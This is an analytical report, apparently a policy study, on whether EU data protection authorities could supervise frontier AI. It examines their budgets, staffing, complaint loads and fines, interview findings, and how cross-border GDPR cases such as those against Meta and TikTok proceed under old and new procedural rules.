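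Whether a DPA should oversee frontier AI depends on whether that goal conflicts with protecting privacy. Biber distinguishes complementary tasks, where work on one makes the other easier, from substitutes, where it makes the other harder. Research into how models memorise their training text is complementary, since it would help a DPA protect privacy and teach its staff how models work. The tasks are more like substitutes when they need the same staff, because an engineer who spends a month on a data leak can't spend it testing models for dangerous capabilities.

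The usual remedy is to split the agency. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety role to a separate regulator. This precedent arguably fits the EU's AI Office better than it fits a DPA. According to Novelli and colleagues, the decision that created the Office also gave it the aims of promoting AI's economic benefits and strengthening EU competitiveness. Investment is easier to count than averted disasters, so the theory is a reason to worry about a specialist agency like the Office too.

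Splitting tasks between agencies has limits, however. Biber points out that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land, since they would need another agency to coordinate them. Privacy and safety can be similarly hard to separate when both concern the same chatbot.

### A numerical example of crowding out

Complaints are easy to count, and DPAs must handle them. Novelli and colleagues note that the GDPR lets individuals take a DPA to court if it doesn't handle their complaint. But if a DPA never opens an inquiry on its own initiative, there is no complainant to sue it.

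Suppose a DPA has 100 staff and receives 4,000 complaints a year, and each person can handle 50 a year. (These figures are invented; real caseloads vary widely between countries.) Complaints then occupy 80 people, leaving 20 for all the work the DPA chooses to do.

| Situation | Staff | Complaints | Staff needed for complaints | Staff left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 4,000 | 80 | 20 |
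| Complaints rise by 10% | 100 | 4,400 | 88 | 12 |
| Government adds an AI task, with 15 more staff | 115 | 5,000 | 100 | 15 |

In the second row, a 10% rise in complaints cuts discretionary work by 40%, because complaints take up four times as many staff as discretionary work does.

In the third row, the government gives the DPA responsibility for AI and pays for 15 more people, but the new role brings in 1,000 complaints about AI. Handling them takes 20 people, so the DPA has fewer people for work it chooses itself, even though its total staff has grown.

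A law could stop anyone from moving the 15 new staff to complaints, so that they could spend all their time on AI inquiries. But the other 100 would then have to handle all 5,000 complaints, and the DPA's discretionary privacy work would fall from 20 people to none. Protecting the AI team is worth doing only if the government also pays for handling the complaints that the team attracts.

### Expertise, culture and mixed aims

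Novelli and colleagues say that Germany's state DPAs know privacy well but might not fully address AI's broader impacts. A parliament could respond by adding physical safety and security to a DPA's legal aims, but the staff might not pursue them. Biber blames the Forest Service's neglect of wildlife partly on its strong professional culture, which new recruits absorbed, and a DPA full of privacy lawyers might change just as slowly. But Biber also describes how Congress used procedural requirements to influence such cultures. From 1970, it required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major projects in advance, and by 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full studies and 50,000 shorter ones a year. A law could similarly require a DPA to publish a safety assessment of each frontier model.

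A lack of technical skill is a weakness, but a new agency would start with no staff and hire from the same small pool of specialists. Poland's argument that specialists are scarce is a reason not to have 27 DPAs each set up a laboratory to test frontier models, and it applies equally to asking every sector regulator to do so. It supports having a single team but doesn't show which institution should house it.

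Another objection is that a company would face one regulator with two aims. Novelli and colleagues imagine a healthcare system that uses sensitive patient data. The AI Office might stress the system's medical benefits while the EDPB insists on strict data protection. Hajduk, in *AI Act and GDPR*, warns that parallel enforcement structures could create legal uncertainty. A DPA that did both jobs would give the company one answer, but it would settle the conflict internally, and outsiders might never learn what it gave up.

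Biber describes two ways to keep such conflicts in the open. One agency can comment on another's decisions, or it can have the power to block them. A DPA could play either role alongside a specialist AI regulator. Comments take little effort, but the regulator can easily ignore them. A veto is harder to ignore, but it brings delay and lawsuits, which would be a serious problem when models change every few months.

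The risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is another reason to prefer a body with a broad remit. A regulator dedicated to frontier AI would deal with a handful of developers, rely on them for information, and probably hire from them and lose staff to them. A DPA also supervises hospitals, police forces and shops, so it depends less on any one industry. But its country may depend heavily on a few large companies. *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a student working paper, describes the concern that companies choose their EU headquarters partly to get a convenient regulator. A lenient regulator isn't necessarily captured, though, since Biber's theory offers another explanation for neglect.

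### One authority or many

The choice between a DPA and a specialist regulator is easily confused with the choice between central and national enforcement. *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law* (Söderlund and Larsson, 2024) compares centralised and decentralised enforcement and argues that each has its own difficulties. It classes the GDPR as largely decentralised and draws lessons from it for the AI Act.

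Zhou blames this structure for many of the GDPR's problems. National authorities interpreted the law differently, and they had to work through a lead authority that could become a bottleneck. Zhou expects the AI Office to avoid these problems with general-purpose models because it alone supervises them for the whole EU. For most other AI systems, Zhou considers the AI Act even more decentralised than the GDPR because it has no lead authority for cross-border cases.

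The AI Act also has no equivalent of the EDPB's power to settle disputes. Novelli and colleagues point out that the AI Board can't overrule a national authority. They consider this a possible weakness, especially if a government with declining democratic standards wants to use AI for surveillance. On this point the GDPR's much-criticised system is better than the AI Act's.

*The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, maps how countries carry out four EU digital laws and finds the line between central and national enforcement "far more porous" than lawyers usually allow. In principle, the EU could create a central data protection authority with a frontier AI division, or 27 specialist AI agencies that stall over one another's cases. Zhou's evidence supports having a single decision-maker on frontier models, but it has little bearing on whether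 that decision-maker should have a background in privacy.

A central body could also be separate from the Commission. Novelli and colleagues suggest turning the AI Office into an agency with its own legal identity, like the European Medicines Agency. The new agency would be less subject to the Commission's politics and could issue binding decisions itself, but it might become isolated or diverge from EU policy.

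### Three explanations of weak GDPR enforcement

*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) links the GDPR's early problems to scarce resources and friction between national and EU administration. Zhou gives similar reasons. Söderlund's doctoral thesis (2025) argues more generally that a regulator's results depend not only on its legal powers but also on its resources, its activity and its independence from political and industry pressure.

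Which agency would oversee AI well depends on whether the DPAs' problems come mainly from their mandate, the cross-border procedure, or a lack of money and skilled staff.

| If the main cause is | A DPA with an AI task | A new AI agency | A sector regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Neglects frontier safety until its legal aims change, and perhaps for years afterwards | Does better, because it has one clear aim | Handles AI in its own industry, but nobody covers general-purpose models |
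| Procedure | Works well on national cases and stalls on cross-border ones | Stalls too if national agencies share cases as DPAs do; a single EU agency avoids this | Depends on how its industry handles cross-border cases |
| Capacity | Improves with money and skilled staff | Does no better on the same budget, and worse while it sets up | Does well if it is already rich in staff and skills |

The predictions differ enough to test against the record. If procedure is the main cause, the same DPA should be much slower on cross-border cases than on comparable national ones. If capacity is the main cause, well-funded DPAs should outperform poorly funded ones on both kinds of case. If the mandate is the main cause, even a well-funded DPA working on a national case should put complaints and other compulsory work ahead of large investigations.

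The causes can make one another worse. The GDPR's procedure sends many of the biggest technology cases to Ireland, whose DPA, according to Zhou, received less than a third of the extra funding it requested for 2020. By concentrating the work there, the procedure caused much of the shortage of money behind the delay. More funding would help, and so would sending the cases elsewhere.

Zhou also reports criticism that lead authorities prefer advising companies to investigating them. Such a preference might come from their mandate, since DPAs have to do both, or from limited capacity, since advice takes fewer resources than litigation. Or the people in charge might believe that advice works better. A new agency whose leaders held the same belief would behave the same way, whatever its budget or legal aims.

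### What theory cannot settle

Theory can show which effects matter, but not how large they are. In the numerical example, the new AI task left the DPA worse off because it brought 1,000 complaints. With 750, the DPA would have broken even, and with 500 it would have gained five people for discretionary work. A mandate confined to frontier models might bring far fewer complaints than one covering every hiring tool and exam grader, or it might bring a very large number from people annoyed with their chatbots. Estimating the number more precisely would require caseload figures.

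The same problem affects economies of scope, because a cost formula can't show how many of a DPA's engineers could learn to evaluate a frontier model, or how many evaluators would accept a DPA's salary. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model responds to pay, but many people join a regulator because they care about its purpose. If a DPA recruited people who cared about catastrophic risk and let them focus on it, they might do excellent work that no annual report could measure. They might also leave after two years if the DPA kept lending them to its complaints department.

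## Budgets, staff and output of data protection authorities

Almost every DPA in the EU has grown since 2020, but most still say they lack money and staff. All but one had a larger budget in 2024 than in 2020, and all but two had more staff, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Yet 20 DPAs told their joint board, the EDPB, in 2023 that their funding was insufficient, and 23 said they had too few staff, according to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA).

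The workload may have grown even faster than the budgets, or the DPAs may have money but be unable to hire the engineers they need. The campaign group noyb argues instead that the DPAs could act against large companies but choose not to.

### Budgets and staff since 2020

Growth in budgets and staff varied widely between DPAs. The European Commission reports that between 2020 and 2024 the budget of Cyprus's DPA grew by 130%, Austria's by 107% and Bulgaria's by 100%. Greece's fell by 15%. Slovakia's rose by 6% and Czechia's by 8%, both less than inflation. Ireland's DPA had the largest growth in staff, at 79%, while Cyprus's added only 4% even though its budget had more than doubled.

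Budgets are harder to compare. The EDPB (2022) warned readers to allow for differences in authorities' duties and expenses. All of them have duties beyond the GDPR, such as supervising how the police handle data, and Ireland's authority also runs many of the biggest technology cases for the whole EU. The EDPB (2023) also left blanks where an authority didn't collect a figure, and its 2023 numbers were provisional.

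The Commission's staff figures also count engineers together with lawyers and administrators, although the number of engineers matters most for frontier AI. ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* describes an old report by Brave, a browser company, which found that only 3% of the UK authority's 680 staff, or about 20 people, focused on technology and privacy. The authority was then the largest and most expensive in Europe.

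The EDPB itself is small. Its annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, lists a budget of €8.8 million, 47 staff including administrative support, and more than 500 meetings organised that year. With hindsight, Isabelle Vereecken, who heads the secretariat, would have asked for more staff in 2018. The EDPB secured an increase for 2026.

### Complaints and fines by country

DPAs together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, according to the European Commission. In 2022 Germany's authorities received 32,300 and Italy's 30,880, while Croatia's received 271. By the time of the Commission's report, DPAs had opened more than 20,000 inquiries on their own initiative, with Germany, Hungary, Austria and France accounting for about 70% of them. Each inquiry counts once in this total, whether it involved a short exchange of letters or years of forensic work.

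DPAs imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, based on the sum of the country figures in the EDPB's annual report. The report gives the total value of these fines as €1.146 billion in the text and €1.161 billion in the table. The country figures add up to the table's total.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total value | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
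| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

Slovakia imposed a quarter of all the fines but collected 0.04% of the money. Ireland and France accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the value. Law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, notes that one fine against TikTok made up almost half of the EU-wide total, and that 2024 was the first year the total fell.

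Some of the cases behind these numbers are minor, such as the €2,556 fine Bulgaria's DPA gave a public registry for unlawfully sharing the names, ID numbers and signatures of 272 people. Others take technical skill to investigate. Croatia's DPA fined a bank €1.5 million because its mobile app scanned customers' phones and sent a list of their installed apps to the bank's central database. This affected about 434,000 people, few of whom could have noticed. A small authority can evidently handle such a case, though Croatia's may have had more time for it because it receives so few complaints.

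### Ireland's workload in 2025

Ireland's DPA, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), recorded 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% from 11,091 in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2025* defines a "case" as any contact that needs further work after the first query. The count excludes notices of data breaches, of which there were another 6,521. It includes requests for advice, although the report's foreword describes the 45% rise as a rise in complaints.

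Only 3,385 of the new cases went on to the complaint-handling process, 27% more than in 2024. To qualify, a case had to concern the person's own data and a possible breach of their rights, and the DPC had to be the right authority to examine it.

The DPC concluded 2,569 complaints in 2025, up 9%, but took on 816 more than it concluded. Clearing that difference at the same pace would take almost four months. About two-thirds of the complaints it concluded (1,691) dated from before 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's figure for Ireland, a median of three months per complaint, unless that figure includes simpler cases. The DPC concluded 11,734 cases of all kinds in 2025, 80% of which had arrived that year.

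Most of this work is very different from overseeing a frontier developer. The most common complaint, at 42%, was that an organisation had failed to give people a proper copy of their data. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that most such complaints arose from another problem, such as a falling-out with an employer, a dispute over money or poor customer service. Half of the breach notices concerned correspondence sent to the wrong person. When organisations ignored the DPC, its staff visited them. The 13 visits in 2025 included visits to restaurants, a doctor's surgery and a solicitor's office.

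AI has already made the DPC's existing job harder, even without the task of supervising AI developers. The DPC says that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complicated, and that the results are often inaccurate or invalid.

The DPC's staff has grown, though more slowly than its cases. Euronews (2025) reported an increase from 213 people in early 2024 to 251, and the DPC had 295 by the end of 2025. Its funding for 2025 was €29.12 million, only about €1 million more than the year before. It concluded roughly 42 cases per employee in 2024 and 40 in 2025, a small dip that is unsurprising with so many new staff.

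In the last section's invented example, rising complaints used up the staff available for inquiries. In Ireland, much of the increase seems to have gone onto the waiting list instead. The DPC says its response times suffered, but it still announced three large inquiries in 2025, including one into the use of personal data from X to train AI. It also issued four final decisions in large-scale inquiries. Three separate teams do that work, each under its own deputy commissioner, which probably makes it harder to move their staff to complaints.

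### Does the number of fines measure enforcement?

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) uses EDPB statistics to argue that DPAs barely enforce the law. Between 2018 and 2023, on average, 1.3% of cases ended in a fine, counting both complaints and own-initiative inquiries. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%. Ireland's was 0.26%, France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%, or about one case in 3,000. The average is plausible, since the Commission's own totals for fines, complaints and inquiries give a rate of roughly 1.2%.

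noyb is not a neutral observer. It brings complaints to these authorities and litigates against them when it thinks they have handled a case badly. The underlying data come from the authorities themselves, though, so the more important issue is whether fines per case is a good measure.

The share of complaints that end in a fine has serious flaws as a measure of a DPA's success. Many people who complain only want their file, and if the DPA gets it for them with a phone call, the case has ended well without a fine. DPAs have settled more than 20,000 complaints amicably. Some complaints are also duplicates. One official told FRA about receiving a hundred nearly identical complaints about the same use of data. If the DPA had fined whoever was responsible, its success rate would have been 1%. Denmark's DPA can't impose administrative fines.

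noyb also compares Spain's 378 fines from 15,128 complaints in 2022 with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. But a speed camera records the offence, while a complaint is only an allegation and may be unfounded. noyb has a better point about simple breaches, such as unanswered requests for data or unlawful cookie banners, which DPAs could punish quickly and in a standard way.

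The measure also leaves out the size of the fines. In 2025 Ireland imposed four fines and took on 3,385 complaints, so it would score about 0.1%, even though it fined TikTok €530 million that year. Slovakia would score far better with fines that would hardly affect a large technology company.

DPAs can also issue reprimands and order companies to change what they do, but some authorities take few decisions even when these measures are counted alongside fines. According to the European Commission, German authorities took 3,261 decisions imposing a fine or another corrective measure in 2022, about one for every ten complaints they received. The Dutch DPA took 17, or one for every 770 complaints. A preference for orders over fines therefore can't explain the low Dutch rate.

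noyb argues that money can't explain it either. The Dutch DPA's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 it had almost €37 million and imposed fines of €1.98 million. That is awkward for anyone who thinks funding is the whole problem, but the budget started from a low base. The Dutch justice ministry had commissioned three studies, and these confirmed that the DPA was in financial difficulty, according to FRA. Big inquiries also take years, so new money shows up late in the figures. noyb's data on fines end in 2023, and in 2024 the Dutch DPA fined Uber €290 million. In 2025 its total was back down to €1.2 million. When one case can change the total this much, annual fines are a poor guide to whether an authority is improving.

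A comparison across countries avoids relying on the Dutch case alone. The table sets changes in budgets beside noyb's fine rates for five DPAs.

| Country | Change in budget, 2020–2024 | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | +130% | 3.12% |
| Bulgaria | +100% | 4.19% |
| Netherlands | +62% | 0.03% |
| Slovakia | +6% | 6.84% |
| Greece | −15% | 2.65% |

There is no obvious pattern, but five countries are too few to prove anything, and a small budget may still be small after it doubles. Still, if lack of money were the main reason authorities issue few fines, Slovakia and Greece should not be among the countries with the highest rates of fines.

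The spread is also evidence that the DPAs' mandate is not solely to blame. They all enforce the same regulation and have the same list of tasks, yet Slovakia's rate is more than 200 times the Netherlands'. National procedures, the mix of cases and leaders' choices must account for much of the difference.

### Interviews in all 27 member states

At the Commission's request, FRA carried out 70 interviews with DPA staff between June 2022 and June 2023, covering all 27 member states. In most countries it spoke to the head of the authority, an official responsible for cooperation and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions. Five DPAs took part in fewer interviews, mainly because they were too busy.

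FRA did not check what interviewees told it. It also kept them and their countries anonymous, so readers cannot compare a complaint about funding with that authority's budget. Few agency heads will volunteer that they have enough money, and FRA's 16 open questions were about challenges, which invites people to describe problems.

Even so, the answers don't seem to be a coordinated attempt to get more funding. At two DPAs, legal officers said that a lack of resources stopped them from opening some inquiries, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. Managers who were exaggerating to get bigger budgets would be expected to report worse shortages than their staff did.

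#### Complaints and own-initiative inquiries

Most interviewees said that complaints took resources away from own-initiative inquiries. One remembered doing more inspections when there were fewer complaints, and would have liked to do more in healthcare and telecoms. Another said that most cases were disputes between two private individuals. A third interviewee said, "We are dealing with trees, instead of the forest." Several pointed out that people can't complain about what they can't see, and that much of what happens to their data online is hidden from them.

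This supports the prediction that the DPAs' mandate pushes them towards complaints, especially since some of the people who reported shortages worked at authorities with large budget increases. But the law may give DPAs more discretion than the interviewees think. The GDPR requires a DPA to investigate complaints only "to the extent appropriate", and the European Commission says DPAs may divide their resources among their tasks as they see fit. The interviewees' caution is understandable, since people can take a DPA to court over how it handled their complaint.

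Some authorities have found ways to free up time. According to FRA, Denmark's DPA mapped its procedures and cut unnecessary steps. Its processing time fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022, which let it do more advisory and preventive work. Spain's DPA uses automated procedures to sort complaints by seriousness, and several others group similar complaints and investigate them together.

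#### Hiring technical staff

In almost ten member states, interviewees said their DPA had too few IT experts; one authority had two. At eight or more DPAs, specialists tended to leave for the private sector after the DPA had trained them. National rules often prevent a DPA from offering competitive pay, and some DPAs have to recruit through general civil service competitions, which mostly attract generalists. One interviewee complained that some other public agencies were allowed to pay their specialists more.

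The shortage affects even basic parts of investigations. One interviewee said the DPA lacked the police's expertise in copying a company's server and getting past its security. Other DPAs couldn't afford portable equipment for examining devices on site. In two countries, DPAs investigated only in the capital because travel cost too much. An authority without technical staff has to rely on what the company tells it, which would be especially risky with a frontier developer.

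#### New technologies

FRA also asked whether DPAs could cope with technologies such as AI, facial recognition and connected cars. Most interviewees thought the GDPR gave them adequate tools in theory, but most felt mostly unprepared to use them on new technologies. Most said their authority had almost no practical experience of such cases. The authorities lacked IT experts, and their existing staff lacked the time to research or test anything.

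Officials with some experience described problems that a supervisor of frontier AI would also face. An inspector's access depended partly on whether the company trusted them with its trade secrets. Companies based in the United States or China were even harder to inspect. Officials also struggled to judge whether an AI system's decisions could be explained. One wondered whether the GDPR would apply to an algorithm that had learned from personal data but no longer used any.

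DPAs differed, however, and Poland's had set up a Department of New Technologies to advise its other departments. The interviews began about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of these officials were speaking before their authorities had dealt with generative AI.

### What has changed since 2023

The DPAs have since tried to share technical skills instead of building them separately in every country. The EDPB hires outside specialists through its Support Pool of Experts. In 2025 it published their reports on privacy risks in large language models and on checking algorithms for bias, along with two training courses on AI. In October 2025 it ran a training event on AI and AI auditing, with 50 participants from 24 countries. According to the EDPB, staff from the French DPA and the European Data Protection Supervisor described their experience of auditing AI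 models at the event.

That improves on the situation interviewees described, but it amounts to about two people per country. The published material covers data protection rather than dangerous capabilities.

DPAs have also begun to share staff. When customers in several countries complained about Vinted, a second-hand clothing site based in Lithuania, the Dutch, French and Polish DPAs helped the Lithuanian one to investigate. In July 2026 the EDPB (2026) announced further steps, under which DPAs that receive complaints would make resources available to lead authorities where useful. This could help a small country that hosts a big company, but it doesn't increase the total number of specialists.

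Meanwhile, data protection authorities have taken on more tasks. In 2023 the EDPB said that resources were not keeping pace with the new responsibilities that EU digital laws might bring. It raised the problem again in its response to the Commission's 2024 report, saying that its ability to meet new challenges would depend on additional money and staff.

### Money, skills or will?

Some DPAs are clearly short of money. One can't pay for train tickets, and a 2021 staff audit by Lithuania's justice ministry found that the country's DPA needed twice as many people. The audit is stronger evidence than the interviews, because ministries have little reason to exaggerate what an agency needs. But money doesn't explain why authorities with the same duties produce such different results, and the DPAs that gained most from 2020 to 2024 don't stand out as the toughest.

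noyb blames a lack of "political willpower", and its best evidence is its own record. It says that almost 40% of the value of all fines up to 2023, or €1.69 billion, resulted from its litigation. Nearly all of that came from two cases against Meta, in which the EDPB had to step in before the Irish DPC imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. In a dispute of this kind the lead authority has already investigated and drafted a decision, so a lack of staff is a poor explanation for the outcome. The European Commission counted nine such disputes by late 2023, and in every one the EDPB told the lead authority to change its draft. That may show timidity, or it may show that lawyers disagreed about a new law.

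A DPA's apparent reluctance to enforce the law can also be a reasonable response to legal costs. Companies often challenge a DPA's decisions in court, and the DPA has to pay for the defence. In Romania, companies and other organisations challenged all 26 decisions that found a breach. Belgium's DPA lost 39% of the challenges against it. An authority with few lawyers may well prefer a quiet settlement to a fine it might spend years defending.

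The evidence is most consistent on skills. Officials in many countries described trouble hiring and keeping technical staff, and the EDPB says the same. noyb's figures are consistent with this, since an authority can issue hundreds of small fines without employing any engineers. This shortage also matters most for frontier AI. A parliament can raise a DPA's budget in a single vote, but the extra money won't attract people who can evaluate frontier models if civil service rules cap their pay. A new agency with the same pay caps would have the same problem.

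## How cross-border GDPR cases proceed and where they stall

Facebook has users in every EU country, but only one DPA leads an investigation into what Facebook does with their data. Under this arrangement, known as the one-stop-shop, a company doesn't have to answer to every authority about the same conduct. The other authorities still have a say in the result, but a case can stall at several stages.

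### From complaint to final decision

People can complain to the DPA in their own country, wherever the company has its offices. That DPA works out whether the case crosses borders and which authority should lead it. The lead authority is normally the DPA of the country where the company has its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data. DPAs ran 1,173 procedures in 2025 to identify the lead authority and the others concerned, according to the EDPB (2026). If they can't agree on who leads, the EDPB decides. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any DPA can act against it.

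The lead authority then investigates and must share relevant information with the other DPAs. The GDPR itself sets no deadline for this stage. The company can slow the investigation by contesting questions or claiming that documents are confidential. The lead authority can also leave the case untouched, and the other DPAs have few ways to make it act.

Eventually the lead authority sends the others a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. The draft becomes final if none of them do. If any authority objects, the lead authority can revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB, and the GDPR sets no deadline for the referral either. Once the Board has a complete file, it has up to two months to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must follow the Board's decision and issue its own final decision within a month.

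The company can then go to court, and since February 2026 it has had two routes. Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026) explains that the company can challenge the Board's decision before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and the lead authority's decision before national judges.

A DPA that sees an urgent need to act can impose measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. It can then ask the EDPB to order final measures, and the Board has two weeks to answer once the file is complete.

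### Why the largest companies fall to Ireland

Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft have their EU bases in Ireland. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* attributes this to favourable taxes. By 2021, Ireland's DPC was receiving 21% of the complaints that DPAs referred to one another, and seven countries, including Ireland, handled 72% of them.

The procedure takes no account of how many staff a DPA has or where a company's users live. If the EU had DPAs supervise frontier models under the same rules, the location of each developer's European head office would determine which DPA regulated it.

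### Facebook and Instagram, 2018 to 2026

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on behalf of an Austrian and a Belgian user. At midnight that day Meta, then called Facebook, had changed its legal basis for personalised advertising from consent to contract. noyb's *Meta prohibited from use of personal data for advertising* (2023) summarises Meta's argument that the ads were part of the service it owed its users and so didn't require their consent.

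The General Court's *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025), a judgment in a side dispute over access to the file, gives the dates of the Facebook case:

- 30 May 2018: the Austrian DPA passes the complaint to the DPC.
- 6 October 2021: the DPC sends the other DPAs its draft decision, and several of them object.
- 25 July 2022: the DPC, having decided not to follow some of the objections, refers the dispute to the EDPB.
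- 5 December 2022: the EDPB decides.
- 31 December 2022: the DPC adopts its final decision.

The public learned of the fines, which totalled €390 million for the two services, on 4 January 2023. The Facebook case took 1,681 days from complaint to final decision. Almost three-quarters of that time passed before the other DPAs received a draft decision they could object to.

The objections changed the result. The DPC's draft had accepted Meta's contract argument and faulted the company mainly for explaining itself poorly to users. Ten authorities objected to the legal basis, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. One regulator told The Irish Times (2023) that the majority against the Irish draft was well above the two-thirds required. The DPC had proposed fines of up to €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram,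 and the final €390 million was between six and seven times that combined maximum. noyb puts the increase at more than tenfold, but it compares the total for both services with the draft fine for Facebook alone. A faster procedure without objections would have left Meta with a much smaller fine and its contract argument accepted.

The dispute continued after the fines because the Board had also told the DPC to open a new investigation into all of Facebook's and Instagram's data processing. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this. It lost in January 2025, as The Brussels Times' *Personal data* reported. The regulators had spent two years arguing over whether the DPC had to investigate.

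Meta, meanwhile, turned to another legal basis, "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that basis for personalised advertising in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Later that year the EDPB used its urgent procedure to order final measures covering both contract and legitimate interest. Meta also challenged this decision, and the General Court heard the case in March 2026 (Newman, 2026, *Meta Platforms asks EU court to annul 'urgent' decision*).

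Meta's challenges to the EDPB's decisions of December 2022 were also still open in February 2026, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. One reason is that it was unclear whether a company could challenge an EDPB decision directly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) settled that question by ruling that a challenge by WhatsApp, another Meta service, was admissible. The court sent the case back to the General Court, which had yet to consider whether the EDPB's decision was right. By then, more than seven years had passed since the DPC began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018.

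### TikTok, 2021 to 2026

The TikTok case began without a complaint. During routine contact with TikTok, the DPC learned that the company's employees in China had remotely accessed personal data stored elsewhere, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*. The GDPR treats such access as sending data abroad, which requires safeguards. The DPC opened an inquiry in September 2021. In April 2025, it fined TikTok €530 million and ordered the company to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months.

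The TikTok inquiry took 43 months even though no dispute reached the EDPB, which issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025. Most of that time must have gone into the investigation, the company's defence and the drafting.

TikTok appealed on 11 grounds. Ireland's High Court put the suspension on hold in November 2025, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. On 3 June 2026 the High Court ruled on the appeal. It upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law and left the fine in place, but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension order, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* reported that the DPC was still considering at the end of June whether to pursue new sanctions. No suspension had taken effect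 by then, almost five years after the inquiry began.

The High Court had put the suspension on hold because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to quantify. A judge might weigh things differently for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a frontier developer could ask for the same kind of delay whoever its regulator was, and the regulator would have to persuade a court that the danger was too urgent to allow it.

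### Cross-border cases in numbers

Open disputes like the one over Facebook are rare. By January 2023, the EDPB had used its power to issue binding decisions in six of more than 500 cross-border cases, according to The Irish Times.

DPAs registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024. They also started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982, according to McCann FitzGerald. The 2025 procedures included 572 final decisions. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one case can involve several procedures and many decisions concern complaints from earlier years. Many of the decisions are also minor. Ireland alone put 163 amicable settlements through the one-stop-shop in 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

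The EDPB regards the lack of binding decisions in 2025 as progress in building consensus. That's plausible, since the DPAs have by now settled many of the questions that divided them in 2018. Lead authorities may also be avoiding the most contentious cases, or softening their drafts to get them through. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations or show how long cases take.

Ireland's DPC reported that it concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, but it received 315. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year. Of the four large inquiries it finished in 2025, only the TikTok case was cross-border, and the other three concerned Irish public bodies.

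Critics of the DPC often cite a much worse figure from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. It found that Ireland was leading 164 cases of EU-wide significance in May 2021 and that 98% were unresolved. The DPC had sent the other authorities four draft decisions in three years, while Spain's DPA had sent 41 with a smaller budget and fewer staff.

The DPC told ITPro that the figures were inaccurate, and that it had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other DPAs and resolved over 600. The two sides seem to have been counting different things. A DPA can resolve a complaint by getting someone a copy of their file, whereas a case against Facebook needs a full investigation and a draft decision. The ICCL (2022) also disputed the suggestion that Irish law requires formal decisions in fewer cases than Spanish law, arguing that Ireland's Data Protection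 Act requires a draft decision on every cross-border complaint.

The 98% figure covers the GDPR's first three years and is a poor guide to the present. The ICCL made its count five months before the DPC circulated its draft decision in the Facebook case. By November 2025 the DPC had imposed €4.5 billion in fines under the GDPR. The comparison with Spain is stronger evidence, because both authorities worked under the same cross-border rules and the Spanish one had less money. But Spain doesn't host Apple, Google and Facebook, and a case against a local firm is usually easier to finish.

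### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to fix the procedure with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, *Laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council, 2025). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only investigations opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*. Ireland's 53 open inquiries therefore stay under the old rules.

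The table compares the time each step took in the Facebook case with the new limits.

| Step | Facebook case | Limit under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| First DPA passes on the complaint | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority investigates and circulates a draft | 1,225 days | 6 weeks to confirm that it leads, then 15 months, or up to 27 in complex cases |
| Other DPAs object and the lead authority refers the dispute | 292 days | 4 weeks to object, then 3 months |
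| EDPB decides | 133 days | 4 weeks to check the objections, then normally up to 2 months |
| Lead authority issues the final decision | 26 days | 1 month |
| Total | 1,681 days (55 months) | About 26 months, or 38 with the full extension |

The total for the new rules assumes that everyone uses all the time allowed and that the lead authority refers the dispute without first revising its draft. A case without a dispute would take about 20 months, or 32 with the extension. In simple cases, the lead authority has 12 months to produce a draft.

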